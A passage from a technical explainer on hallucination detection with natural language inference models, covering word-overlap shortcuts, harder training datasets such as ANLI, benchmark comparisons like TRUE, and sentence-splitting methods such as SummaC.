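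The set-up put the NLI model at a disadvantage. To make the comparison with their two-label detector fair, Kryściński and colleagues removed the neutral examples from MNLI before training, so the model had no training examples of additions that the premise neither supports nor contradicts. It was also tested on whole articles after training on short premises. On the sentence pairs from Falke and colleagues, where the premise is one sentence, it ranked the wrong sentence higher only 32.1% of the time, about as often as ESIM.

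Maynez and colleagues were more positive. Their entailment scores correlated with human judgments of faithfulness much better than word overlap did. BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, did no better than word overlap. But both measures compare a summary with the journalist's version, which often contained hallucinations itself, so they were easy to outperform.

Their model also labelled too many summaries as entailed. It gave that label to 41.8% of the best summarizer's output, but annotators found only 26.9% faithful, so more than a third of the summaries labelled as entailed must have been unfaithful. The true share is probably higher, because a summary counted as unfaithful only if all three annotators had marked the same word as hallucinated.

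The results are compatible partly because correlation and pairwise ranking measure only how well a model's scores order the examples, whereas balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold. BERT's scores for the Fraser sentences illustrate this.

Results also depend on the kind of summary. Maynez and colleagues used XSum, whose one-sentence BBC summaries reword the article heavily and whose hallucinations mostly add new material. Summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles copy much more, so a false sentence can share as many words with the source as a true one. A model that relies on shared words should therefore do better on XSum, and the MNLI model of Kryściński and colleagues scored higher there, at 59.9%. If its main problem had been the missing neutral label, which covers unsupported additions, we would expect it to score lower on XSum. Kryściński and colleagues attribute the higher score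 to MNLI's freely worded, human-written claims, which are more like XSum summaries than copied sentences, and both explanations may be right.

Later models did better without any hallucination labels. For example, the RoBERTa-large model of Badathala and colleagues scored 77.0% on XSum summaries. The earlier figure of about 52% is therefore a poor estimate of what an NLI model can do now, but it is a good reason to measure a model's performance before relying on it.

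### Word overlap

Falke and colleagues suggested that the failures occurred because news differs from the text in NLI datasets and because NLI models rely on shortcuts such as word overlap. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) had just tested for such shortcuts with HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates to target three faulty rules that a model might learn.

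| Faulty rule | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise entails anything made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

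The rule gives the right answer for only half of the pairs in HANS. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, was nearly perfect on those pairs and far below chance on the rest. Its accuracy was 0% when the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS.

BERT probably encoded enough grammar to do better, since other researchers had found that it could distinguish subjects from objects. But MNLI contains few examples that would train it to use this information. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 that break it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks (such as "I don't care" and "I care"), so a model can learn them as a special case and keep the rule.

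Summarizers make the same kinds of mistakes. One article in the study by Falke and colleagues described courses that New York police cadets might take if a judge approved new training materials. The summary dropped the "if" and reported that the judge had approved the materials. BERT was right on only 49% of the HANS pairs that test clauses after "if" and similar words.

Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data largely fixed BERT's poor performance on HANS, but the improvement did not always extend to types of examples missing from those pairs. When McCoy and colleagues left out passive sentences that entail their active versions, the retrained BERT got all of them wrong. It had probably learned another shortcut from the remaining examples, namely that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

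### Clues in the hypothesis alone

A model can also guess the label without using the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

The clues come from the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote the examples. They had to write an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory sentence for each premise. For contradictions they used words such as "nobody", "never" and "sleeping". For neutral sentences they added a reason or purpose, and for entailed ones they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample entailment for two dogs running through a field was "There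 are animals outdoors."

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into easy examples, which this classifier got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Some of the hard examples may be hard for other reasons, so the gap probably overstates how much the models relied on such clues.

These clues matter in a detector when they change the verdict. If the word "never" pushes a neutral claim toward contradiction, the detector still flags it. But the detector may also wrongly flag a supported claim that contains "never", and it may pass a vague, unsupported claim because entailed sentences in its training data were vague.

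### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The first three rows below cover only pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

| HANS pairs | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, not entailed | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Subsequence, not entailed | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Constituent, not entailed | 5.3% | 40.7% |
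| All pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% |

RoBERTa is much better when a hypothesis rearranges the words of the premise. It still accepts about 70% of the false hypotheses that copy an unbroken stretch of words from the premise, which is not apparent from the overall score of 74.5%.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested which surface patterns the models use. They found ten that predict labels in MNLI, had GPT-4o edit each pattern out of a sentence pair without changing the pair's correct label, and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the contrast between words like "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis, although this contrast strongly predicts contradiction in the data. Finding a pattern in a dataset is therefore a reason to test whether a model uses it, but doesn't prove that the model does.

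Larger models and harder training data help but do not remove the problem. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025) reports 79.1% on HANS for DeBERTa-large fine-tuned on ANLI. The paper also tests a variant that marks individual words in the premise as supporting or contradicting the hypothesis and derives its label from those marks. The variant scored only 33.0% on HANS, well below chance, which a developer could hardly have predicted from its ANLI accuracy, since that was close to the first model's (65.8% against 68.1%).

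Switching to a small generative model doesn't solve the problem either. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% on HANS when prompted with a few examples.

Clues to the label also persist in the hypothesis, especially when new datasets reuse old ones. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) compares two Hebrew datasets using a classifier given only the hypothesis. The classifier scored 0.578 on HebNLI, which is translated from English, and 0.424 on a new dataset built from Hebrew sources. Random guessing among three labels would score about 0.33.

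### Checks to run before trusting a score

A developer can test for these weaknesses with 50 to 100 claims that someone has checked against their sources, which is enough to reveal a serious problem. The invented examples below use the source sentence "The council that advised the mayor sued the developer over 12 unfinished flats."

| Check | Claim | Entailment score should be |
|---|---|---|
| None (original claim) | The council sued the developer over 12 flats. | High |
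| Swap subject and object | The developer sued the council over 12 flats. | Low |
| Change a number | The council sued the developer over 21 flats. | Low |
| Copy a misleading stretch | The mayor sued the developer over 12 unfinished flats. | Low |
| Reword | The developer faced a lawsuit from the council over 12 flats. | High |
| Hide the source | The original claim, paired with an unrelated article | Low |

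Someone should read the edited claims, because some edits leave a claim true. For example, swapping the names in "the council met the developer" doesn't make it false. Changing numbers and names is especially relevant to summaries, where Kryściński and colleagues found that most errors involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns.

For each check that should lower the score, it is useful to know both how often the edited claim scores below the original and how often it still passes the threshold. BERT's scores for the Fraser sentences would look fine on the first measure but bad on the second. Similar small edits have exposed weaknesses in many models. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) cites work by Gardner and colleagues in which minimal edits that changed the correct label reduced accuracy by 10% to 25%.

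Hiding the source is also a useful test on a full set of labelled claims, both supported and unsupported. If the scores still separate the two groups, with a ROC AUC clearly above 50%, the detector can tell them apart from the wording of the claims alone, and its normal result overstates how well it checks claims against the source. Replacing the source with an unrelated article is better than leaving it blank, because the model's training data contains nothing like a blank source.

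A word-overlap baseline, which scores each claim by the share of its words that appear in the source, takes a few lines of code. An NLI model that can't beat it adds little. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, applies a similar rule to its own data. The rule labels the pairs with the most overlap as entailment, those in the middle as contradiction and the rest as neutral. It reached an F1 score of 57.0% on the unfiltered data and 39.7% on the hard version.

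Rewording summaries tests for the opposite failure, where a detector rejects a true claim because its phrasing has changed. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite summaries in seven ways that should preserve their accuracy, then rescored them with six automatic measures. Scores from the two versions of SummaC, which use NLI models, changed moderately, and changed most when the rewrite shortened the summary or used an equivalent negation. AlignScore, trained on entailment and other tasks, gave paraphrased legal summaries much lower scores. MiniCheck, a seven-billion-parameter fact-checking model, had the most stable scores but also had trouble with negations. Some rewrites may have changed the meaning slightly. The study checked for this with an NLI model, which is somewhat circular because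 SummaC also relies on NLI models.

The edited claims should stay out of the training data. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT, it did well on sentence patterns in its training data but failed on some others. A detector trained on subject-object swaps could therefore pass the check on edited claims and still accept the Fraser sentence.

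## Training RoBERTa and T5 on harder entailment data

The models that accepted the Fraser sentence were trained on SNLI or MNLI, where premises are short and shared words predict the label well. One response was to train larger models on datasets where such shortcuts fail. The training procedure is nearly the same for each dataset, but it differs between encoders such as RoBERTa and text-to-text models such as T5.

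### Training an encoder

To train RoBERTa, a developer joins each premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a special marker between them, and truncates the result to a maximum length. The sample code for Nie's *roberta large snli mnli fever anli R1 R2 R3 nli*, a public model trained on the same four datasets as the model Badathala and colleagues used, sets this limit at 256 tokens. An SNLI pair fits easily, but most of a news article is cut off, possibly including the evidence for a claim.

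The model turns the sequence into three outputs. Suppose they are 2.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for contradiction. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, and dividing each by the total of 9.41 gives the probabilities in the table. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label:

$$L = -\ln p(\text{correct label})$$

| If the correct label is | Its probability | Loss |
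|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.786 | 0.24 |
| Neutral | 0.175 | 1.74 |
| Contradiction | 0.039 | 3.24 |

Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each output is that label's probability, minus 1 if the label is correct. If the correct label is neutral, the slopes are 0.786 for entailment, −0.825 for neutral and 0.039 for contradiction, so training mostly lowers the entailment output and raises the neutral one. A pair whose correct label has a probability of 0.99 barely changes the weights. Examples the model gets wrong therefore have much more effect than easy ones, which is the main argument for harder data.

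Training makes small adjustments to all of RoBERTa's weights and to the added layer. Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*, trained RoBERTa on MNLI in batches of 48 pairs, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and at most four passes through the data.

After training, code that reads the entailment score must select the right probability from the three, because their order varies between models. Nie's model lists entailment first, then neutral and contradiction. Hugging Face's *nli deberta v3 large* lists contradiction first, then entailment and neutral. Code written for the first model would read the second model's contradiction probability as entailment.

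### Training T5

T5 receives the premise and hypothesis as text, such as "premise: the sun is shining hypothesis: the sun is out in the sky", and learns to output "1" for entailment. If the hypothesis is instead "the cat is shiny", the target is "0". Both examples come from the page for Google's *t5 11b trueteacher and anli*, a detector built on T5-11B.

With only two targets, neutral and contradiction both become "0". Kryściński and colleagues had removed the neutral examples from MNLI to get two labels. Keeping them trains the model to reject unsupported additions, but merging the two labels means the detector can't distinguish an addition from a contradiction.

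The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct target. To get a score, the developer takes the output $z_v$ for every token $v$ in T5's vocabulary at the first position of the answer, and calculates the probability of "1":

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{“1”}}}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

If "1" gets 0.70, "0" gets 0.29 and all other tokens share 0.01, the score is 0.70.

*TRUE* trained T5-11B on ANLI for 25,000 steps, with 32 pairs per step and a learning rate of 0.0001. That comes to 800,000 pairs, or about five passes through the dataset. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) used the same learning rate and batch size. They cut inputs to 512 tokens in training but allowed 2,048 when scoring, and found that longer training inputs made little difference. They also tested the model every 1,000 steps on 1,431 labelled news summaries and kept the best version,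 so even their models trained only on ANLI used some hallucination labels.

### What the datasets cover

| Dataset | Premises | Useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Image captions, 14 words on average | Plain inferences about everyday scenes | Long texts, and the names and figures common in news |
| MNLI | Five genres in training, 22 words on average | Varied styles, including speech | Long texts, reviews, forums and science |
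| FEVER | Evidence from Wikipedia | Checking claims about named people and things | Claims written by models |
| ANLI | Short passages, about half from Wikipedia | Inferences that are hard for earlier models | Long documents |
| VitaminC | Wikipedia text before and after an edit | Noticing small differences in the source | Long documents |
| PAWS | Single sentences, partly from Wikipedia | Tracking who did what | Summaries that leave things out |
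| DocNLI | Documents from older datasets | Long inputs | Realistic errors |

MNLI's transcribed speech is messy. In one pair shown on Hugging Face, a rambling premise describes how baseball teams call up players from lower leagues. The hypothesis, "You lose the things to the following level if the people recall", is labeled "entailment". Such pairs may help with informal text, but they are poor training for checking exact details.

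VitaminC and PAWS target specific shortcuts. For each Wikipedia edit, VitaminC's annotators wrote one claim that the old version supports and the new one refutes, and another for which the reverse holds. If an edit changes a film's earnings from $40 million to $52 million, the claim "The film earned more than $50 million" is false under the old text and true under the new one. The claim appears with both labels, so a model can't infer the label from its wording alone.

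PAWS contains 108,463 pairs made by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back. In one pair, the first sentence credits Tommy Lee with producing some tracks on which Michael Beinhorn plays drums, and the second reverses their roles. Word overlap barely distinguishes paraphrases from non-paraphrases, at 0.938 and 0.934 respectively in *TRUE*'s sample. PAWS labels whether sentences are paraphrases, but a shorter sentence can be faithful to a longer one without being a paraphrase of it. Most of the non-paraphrases do conflict with the original, which limits the number of wrong faithfulness labels.

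### How people wrote ANLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built ANLI by giving each writer a passage and a target label. The writer had to produce a hypothesis with that label that a trained model would misclassify. After each attempt, the writer saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the examples that the model had misclassified.

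| Round | Model to fool | Training pairs | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-large, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 16,946 | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa models, with FEVER and round 1 added | 45,460 | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa models, with round 2 added | 100,459 | 8.6% |

One passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The model predicted entailment for the hypothesis that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. It presumably matched the words without accounting for the contrast. A hallucination detector might make the same mistake on a summary that combines two facts wrongly. In another passage, a crowd chants the name of a goose that had run onto a rugby field, and the hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew its name. The label "entailment" is reasonable but requires a small inference about the crowd's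 beliefs.

Writers tried to fool a model with each ANLI example, but most attempts failed. Across all rounds, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of examples, and checkers confirmed about half of those as model errors. The training set also includes the failed attempts, which appear to make up most of it. The test set contains only confirmed errors. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) labels ANLI's development sets by the type of inference each example requires, to show which skills those errors involve.

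RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 31.1% on the ANLI test set, slightly below chance. Adding FEVER to the training data raised the score to 32.8%, and adding ANLI as well raised it to 53.7%. Accuracy on SNLI and MNLI stayed at about 93% and 91% after training on the harder examples. The initial ANLI score was low partly because many of the test examples were chosen for having fooled similar models.

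### Repeating the sentence test

Barrantes and Herudek (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, tested whether ANLI helps with the errors that Falke and colleagues had found. They trained three small models on MNLI, tested them on the same 373 pairs of correct and incorrect summary sentences, then added ANLI to the training and tested them again.

| Model | Wrong sentence preferred, MNLI | Wrong sentence preferred, MNLI and ANLI |
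|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 28.7% | 24.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| XLNet-base | 20.7% | 19.0% |

RoBERTa's error rate of 17.4% is close to the 16.1% that Falke and colleagues measured for people. But the gain from ANLI was only 15 pairs for BERT and RoBERTa, and six for XLNet. The choice of model mattered more, since RoBERTa trained on MNLI alone did better than BERT trained on both datasets. Results also varied between implementations. BERT trained on MNLI had an error rate of 28.7% here and 35.9% in the original study. Barrantes and Herudek could not explain this difference, which is larger than any of the gains from ANLI.

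Some of the remaining errors, like the one about the Fraser house, come from deleting words in the middle of the source. For example, one source sentence reports that a man named Saleh said a masked militant, who appears in several beheading videos, was a senior figure in an extremist group. RoBERTa strongly preferred the false summary "the man, named only as saleh, appears in several beheading videos". Barrantes and Herudek did not repeat the ranking of whole summaries, so their result doesn't show whether ANLI helps with complete articles.

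### Longer premises

Mishra and colleagues argued that the main problem was the length of the premise. Premises average 22 words in MNLI, but the articles in the FactCC test set average 546. Longer texts also require skills that a single sentence rarely tests, such as working out whom "he" refers to when the name appeared several sentences earlier. Mishra and colleagues had too few labelled summaries to train on, so they used reading-comprehension questions, which come with long passages and several possible answers.

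They kept each passage as the premise and combined the question with each answer to make a hypothesis. For example, "What building were the four captives inside on Tuesday?" and "CNN headquarters" became "The four captives were inside CNN headquarters on Tuesday." The passage entails only the hypothesis made from the correct answer.

A fixed set of grammar rules turned the same question into "The four captives inside on Tuesday were CNN headquarters." A neural model wrote more natural sentences but sometimes dropped or invented information, so Mishra and colleagues used its version only if it was between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the question and answer together. Otherwise they used the rules, or joined the question and answer if the rules failed. This filter is crude, because a sentence of the right length can still contain an invented fact.

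The table shows RoBERTa's results. The second column gives balanced accuracy on FactCC, and the third shows how often the top-ranked summary was correct in the experiment by Falke and colleagues.

| Training data | Average premise, words | FactCC | Correct summary ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 22 | 51.9% | 49.5% |
| CosmosQA | 75 | 56.0% | 49.5% |
| DREAM | 110 | 75.7% | 68.2% |
| MultiRC | 252 | 82.0% | 67.2% |
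| RACE | 271 | 86.6% | 75.7% |

These are large gains from data with no hallucination labels, although Mishra and colleagues used labelled FactCC examples to set the threshold. A model trained on RACE, a set of English exam questions, also beat the FactCC detector.

Length probably explains only part of the gain. RACE has the longest passages, but it also has far more questions (87,866) than MultiRC (27,243) or DREAM (6,116). The RACE model also beat the MNLI model on single-sentence pairs, with 86.6% correct against 81.8%, even though training on long passages gives no obvious advantage there. Learning to reject the plausible wrong answers in exam questions may be just as useful as practice with long texts. The MNLI model improved to 69.9% on FactCC when it compared the claim with one source sentence at a time, so some of its failure came from how the article was presented.

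Results from DocNLI suggest that long premises are not enough. DocNLI combines older datasets for inference, question answering and summarization, and creates many unsupported summaries by replacing words. In one summary about a fire engine in a sinkhole, changing "Tuesday morning" to "Tuesday night" introduced an error, but changing "flooding call" to "emergency call" did not.

Gekhman and colleagues compared DocNLI with ANLI using the same training procedure, with DocNLI limited to 100,000 examples. On *TRUE*'s five summarization datasets, T5-11B averaged 82.0 ROC AUC with ANLI, 80.4 with DocNLI and 80.0 with both. The smaller T5-base improved slightly with both, from 74.8 with ANLI alone to 76.1. Training on DocNLI worked well for CNN/Daily Mail articles, which its examples came from, but on BBC articles T5-11B scored 81.1 with DocNLI and 85.0 with ANLI.

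### The TRUE comparison

*TRUE* shows how a large model trained on ANLI compares with other approaches. Its twelve methods fall into four groups:

- Three count shared words: BLEU, ROUGE and an F1 score for word overlap.
- Five use other language models to compare or score texts: BERTScore, BLEURT, BARTScore, CTC and FactCC.
- Two are NLI detectors: T5-11B trained on ANLI, and SummaC, which compares individual sentences.
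- Two generate questions: Q² and QuestEval.

Q² generates questions about details in the response, answers them from the source, and uses an NLI model to compare the two sets of answers. *TRUE* uses T5-11B for all three steps, so Q² takes much more compute than the ANLI detector. The ensemble in the last column averages the scores of T5-11B, SummaC and Q². All figures are ROC AUC, where random guessing scores 50.

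| Dataset | Examples | T5-11B, ANLI | SummaC | Q² | Word overlap | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK (summaries) | 671 | 89.4 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 76.1 | 91.2 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 1,600 | 80.5 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 61.4 | 82.9 |
| MNBM (summaries) | 2,500 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 68.7 | 46.2 | 76.6 |
| QAGS-CNNDM (summaries) | 235 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 83.5 | 63.8 | 87.7 |
| QAGS-XSum (summaries) | 239 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 51.1 | 84.8 |
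| BEGIN (dialogue) | 836 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 86.4 | 86.2 |
| Q² (dialogue) | 1,088 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 80.9 | 65.9 | 82.8 |
| DialFact (dialogue) | 8,689 | 77.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 72.3 | 90.4 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 8,000 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 | 51.1 | 91.2 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 18,209 | 93.2 | – | 88.4 | 51.8 | – |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 63,054 | 88.3 | – | 81.4 | 61.4 | – |
| Average of the first nine | | 81.5 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 63.8 | 86.0 |

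The average leaves out FEVER and VitaminC because SummaC's NLI model was trained on VitaminC, which includes revised FEVER examples. CTC averaged 79.4, and none of the remaining methods exceeded 72.2.

The top three methods are too close to rank by their averages, especially since about one in ten labels in a random sample were wrong. But T5-11B was clearly best on the BBC summaries in MNBM, and Q² was best on DialFact and PAWS. These different strengths explain why the ensemble gained 4.5 points. In 85% of the cases where the ensemble corrected at least one method, the other two were already right. A developer who can't run all three can still get 83.8 by combining T5-11B and SummaC.

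The word-overlap baseline is weaker than it needs to be because it uses F1, which penalizes a response for leaving out source words. A short summary of a long article scores poorly whatever it contains. The baseline does well on BEGIN, where supported responses share far more words with their source than unsupported ones. A high score on that dataset is therefore little evidence that a detector does more than match words.

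All three leading methods did worse on sources longer than about 200 tokens, although T5-11B and Q² still scored above 82.5 on those longer than 500. Length may not be the only cause. The typical source has 287 to 550 tokens in the summarization datasets but at most 44 in the others, so the long sources come largely from news summarization and the short ones from the other datasets.

### Model size and training data

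*TRUE* also reports 76.8 for T5-Large trained on ANLI, 4.7 points below T5-11B. *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models* (Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) varies both model size and training data, which makes their effects easier to separate. The scores below are averages over all eleven datasets in *TRUE*, so they are not directly comparable with the nine-dataset averages above.

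| Training data | T5-small (60 million) | T5-large (770 million) | T5-XXL (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| ANLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| MNLI, ANLI and WANLI | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| GNLI | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

WANLI contains 102,000 pairs that people and a language model created together. Hosseini and colleagues made GNLI, a synthetic dataset of about 685,000 pairs. One language model wrote premises in 38 styles, from legal documents to song lyrics, and another, adapted to MNLI, wrote the hypotheses and labels. In one pair, the premise describes Cinderella as kind and helpful, and the hypothesis that she was "very kind to everyone" is correctly labeled neutral. About one label in five disagreed with the majority of three human annotators, but the variety of the data seems to have helped more than the errors hurt.

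Going from T5-small to T5-large improved every score by at least 12 points. Going from T5-large to T5-XXL, which is fourteen times larger, added between 1 and 5. Better data can make up for that second difference, since T5-large trained on GNLI outscored T5-XXL trained on MNLI, ANLI or WANLI alone. The choice of training data mattered most for T5-small, whose scores varied by 20 points across datasets, compared with 3 for T5-XXL.

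The benefit of harder training data depended on the model's size and the test set. T5-large scored almost four points higher when trained on ANLI instead of MNLI, but T5-XXL gained almost nothing, and T5-small fell to about chance. T5-small still scored 70% on MNLI, so ordinary NLI accuracy was again a poor guide to detection. For T5-XXL, switching to ANLI raised the score on VitaminC from 84.6 to 90.6 but lowered it on DialFact from 88.3 to 81.1.

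ANLI also has less than half as many pairs as MNLI. Hosseini and colleagues found that T5 usually needed about 300,000 GNLI examples to do well, so ANLI's size may be part of T5-small's problem. Cutting GNLI to MNLI's size barely changed the results, so GNLI's lead does not come from size alone.

Differences between training runs add more uncertainty. Over the nine datasets that *TRUE* averages, Hosseini and colleagues' ANLI results come to 79.2 for T5-large and 81.0 for T5-XXL. The gap is 1.8 points, down from 4.7 in the original comparison, almost entirely because their T5-large scored higher. That comparison alone does not justify paying for an 11-billion-parameter model.

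### The six-dataset mixture

In December 2022, Google uploaded *t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture*, a successor to the ANLI detector. According to its Hugging Face card, it was trained similarly, but on six datasets instead of ANLI: SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, VitaminC, PAWS and SciTail, which recasts science questions as entailment pairs. The model takes the same "premise: ... hypothesis: ..." input and answers "1" or "0".

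The mixture covers more kinds of error than ANLI alone, since VitaminC covers small changes of fact and PAWS covers swapped roles. It lacks long news articles and errors made by language models. The closest evidence that mixing helps comes from Hosseini and colleagues. T5-XXL scored two points higher when trained on their three-dataset mixture than on the best single dataset, but T5-small barely improved. Their mixture included ANLI, so the gain may not carry over.

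*TRUE* no longer tests this model entirely on unseen datasets, because the benchmark includes FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS, which are also in the model's training data. A fair comparison with the ANLI detector should use only the other eight datasets. The model's size is also a practical drawback, since its weights take up about 22 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with less than one for RoBERTa-large.

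### Newer encoders, older data

By 2026, developers had changed the encoder more than the training data. DeBERTa-v3-large has become a common replacement for RoBERTa, but *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, uses a version trained on MNLI alone. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) uses DeBERTa models trained on MNLI, FEVER and ANLI, which all date from 2019 or earlier. Hugging Face's *ettin nli classifier* uses an encoder from the 2025 Ettin family, trained on SNLI and MNLI.

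A better encoder may get more out of the same examples, as RoBERTa did compared with BERT. But it still trains on captions and single sentences, so a developer needs some other way to handle long sources. *HalluScan* does this outside the NLI model. A language model splits the response into $N$ claims, and a search step finds the most relevant passage $e_j$ for each claim $c_j$. The hallucination score is then

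$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(\text{entailment} \mid e_j, c_j)$$

This gives the NLI model short inputs like those in its training data. One invented claim can go unnoticed among several supported ones, as with the average that Falke and colleagues used.

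## Splitting long sources and responses

*Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares the short texts in entailment datasets with the longer ones a detector may have to handle. The lengths below are in tokens.

| Texts | Premise or source, average | Hypothesis or response, average |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 17 | 10 |
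| MNLI | 28 | 13 |
| VitaminC | 43 | 18 |
| FEVER | 48 | 13 |
| ANLI | 80 | 13 |
| News summaries (SummaC benchmark) | 679 | 63 |
| Contracts (ContractNLI) | 2,409 | 19 |

Many NLI models cut inputs off at 512 tokens, and accuracy can fall before that limit. Schuster and colleagues trained a T5 model, SentLI, on the first five datasets in the table. It could handle premises longer than those in its training data but did worse when they exceeded about 400 tokens.

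Splitting avoids both problems. The developer cuts the source and the response into pieces, scores every pair of pieces with the NLI model, and combines the scores. Each input then resembles the model's training pairs. But this takes many runs, since an article of 33 sentences and a summary of three make 99 pairs.

### Combining the scores

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four source sentences and three summary sentences, the last of which the source doesn't support. Each cell of the table shows the probability that the source sentence entails the summary sentence.

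| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The highest score in each column represents the best evidence for that summary sentence. SummaC-ZS, the simpler of the two detectors in the paper, averages these maxima, as Falke and colleagues had done:

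$$\frac{0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04}{3} = 0.67$$

The same NLI model gave a score of 0.91 when given the whole article and the whole summary at once. Splitting lowers the score and shows which sentence is responsible. Without the third sentence, the average would be 0.985.

Even so, the average can be high when a sentence is unsupported, especially in a long response. If nine sentences score 0.98 and a tenth scores 0.04, the average is 0.89. Taking the minimum instead gives 0.04, both here and in the example above.

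However, the average did better when Laban and colleagues tried three rules at each step and measured balanced accuracy on six datasets of labelled news summaries.

| Rule over source sentences | Then minimum over summary sentences | Then mean | Then maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 53.1% | 55.7% | 57.4% |
| Mean | 60.5% | 62.8% | 62.0% |
| Maximum | 68.8% | 72.1% | 69.1% |

With the minimum, a single low score determines the result, and an NLI model sometimes gives a supported sentence a low score, for instance because the wording differs a lot from the source. Such false alarms become more likely as the number of claims grows. The rule for combining scores across source sentences matters more, because most sentences in an article are unrelated to a given claim, and averaging over them dilutes the scores of the relevant ones.

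Oddly, the bottom-right rule, which scores a summary by its best-supported sentence, does as well as the minimum. This is probably partly because the BBC summaries in the benchmark have only one sentence each, so all three rules give them the same score.

The second detector, SummaC-Conv, uses all the scores in a column, which makes it less dependent on a single high score that may be mistaken. It counts how many scores fall into each of several equal-width bins. With five bins, the first column becomes (2, 0, 1, 0, 1), for two scores below 0.2, one between 0.4 and 0.6, and one above 0.8. The third column becomes (4, 0, 0, 0, 0). A small layer with one weight per bin turns the counts into a score for the sentence, and the detector averages the sentence scores. Laban and colleagues used 50 bins and trained the weights on 10,000 examples from FactCC's artificial training data.

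### Results on six datasets

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Documents per minute |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 74.4% | 433 |
| SummaC-ZS | 72.1% | 435 |
| QuestEval (generates questions) | 69.4% | 23 |
| DAE (checks grammatical relations) | 64.2% | 755 |
| FactCC | 62.8% | 13,900 |
| RoBERTa trained on MNLI, whole texts | 61.3% | 6,200 |
| FEQA (generates questions) | 58.7% | 34 |
| Matching names | 56.8% | 55,900 |

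SummaC-Conv beat the best earlier method by five points and ran about 19 times as fast. Its accuracy varied widely, from 62.7% on the Polytope dataset to 89.5% on FactCC's human-labelled test set. On the summaries from Falke and colleagues, it scored 64.7%, below the simpler version's 70.4%. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset using labelled examples, so a developer without labels should expect lower accuracy.

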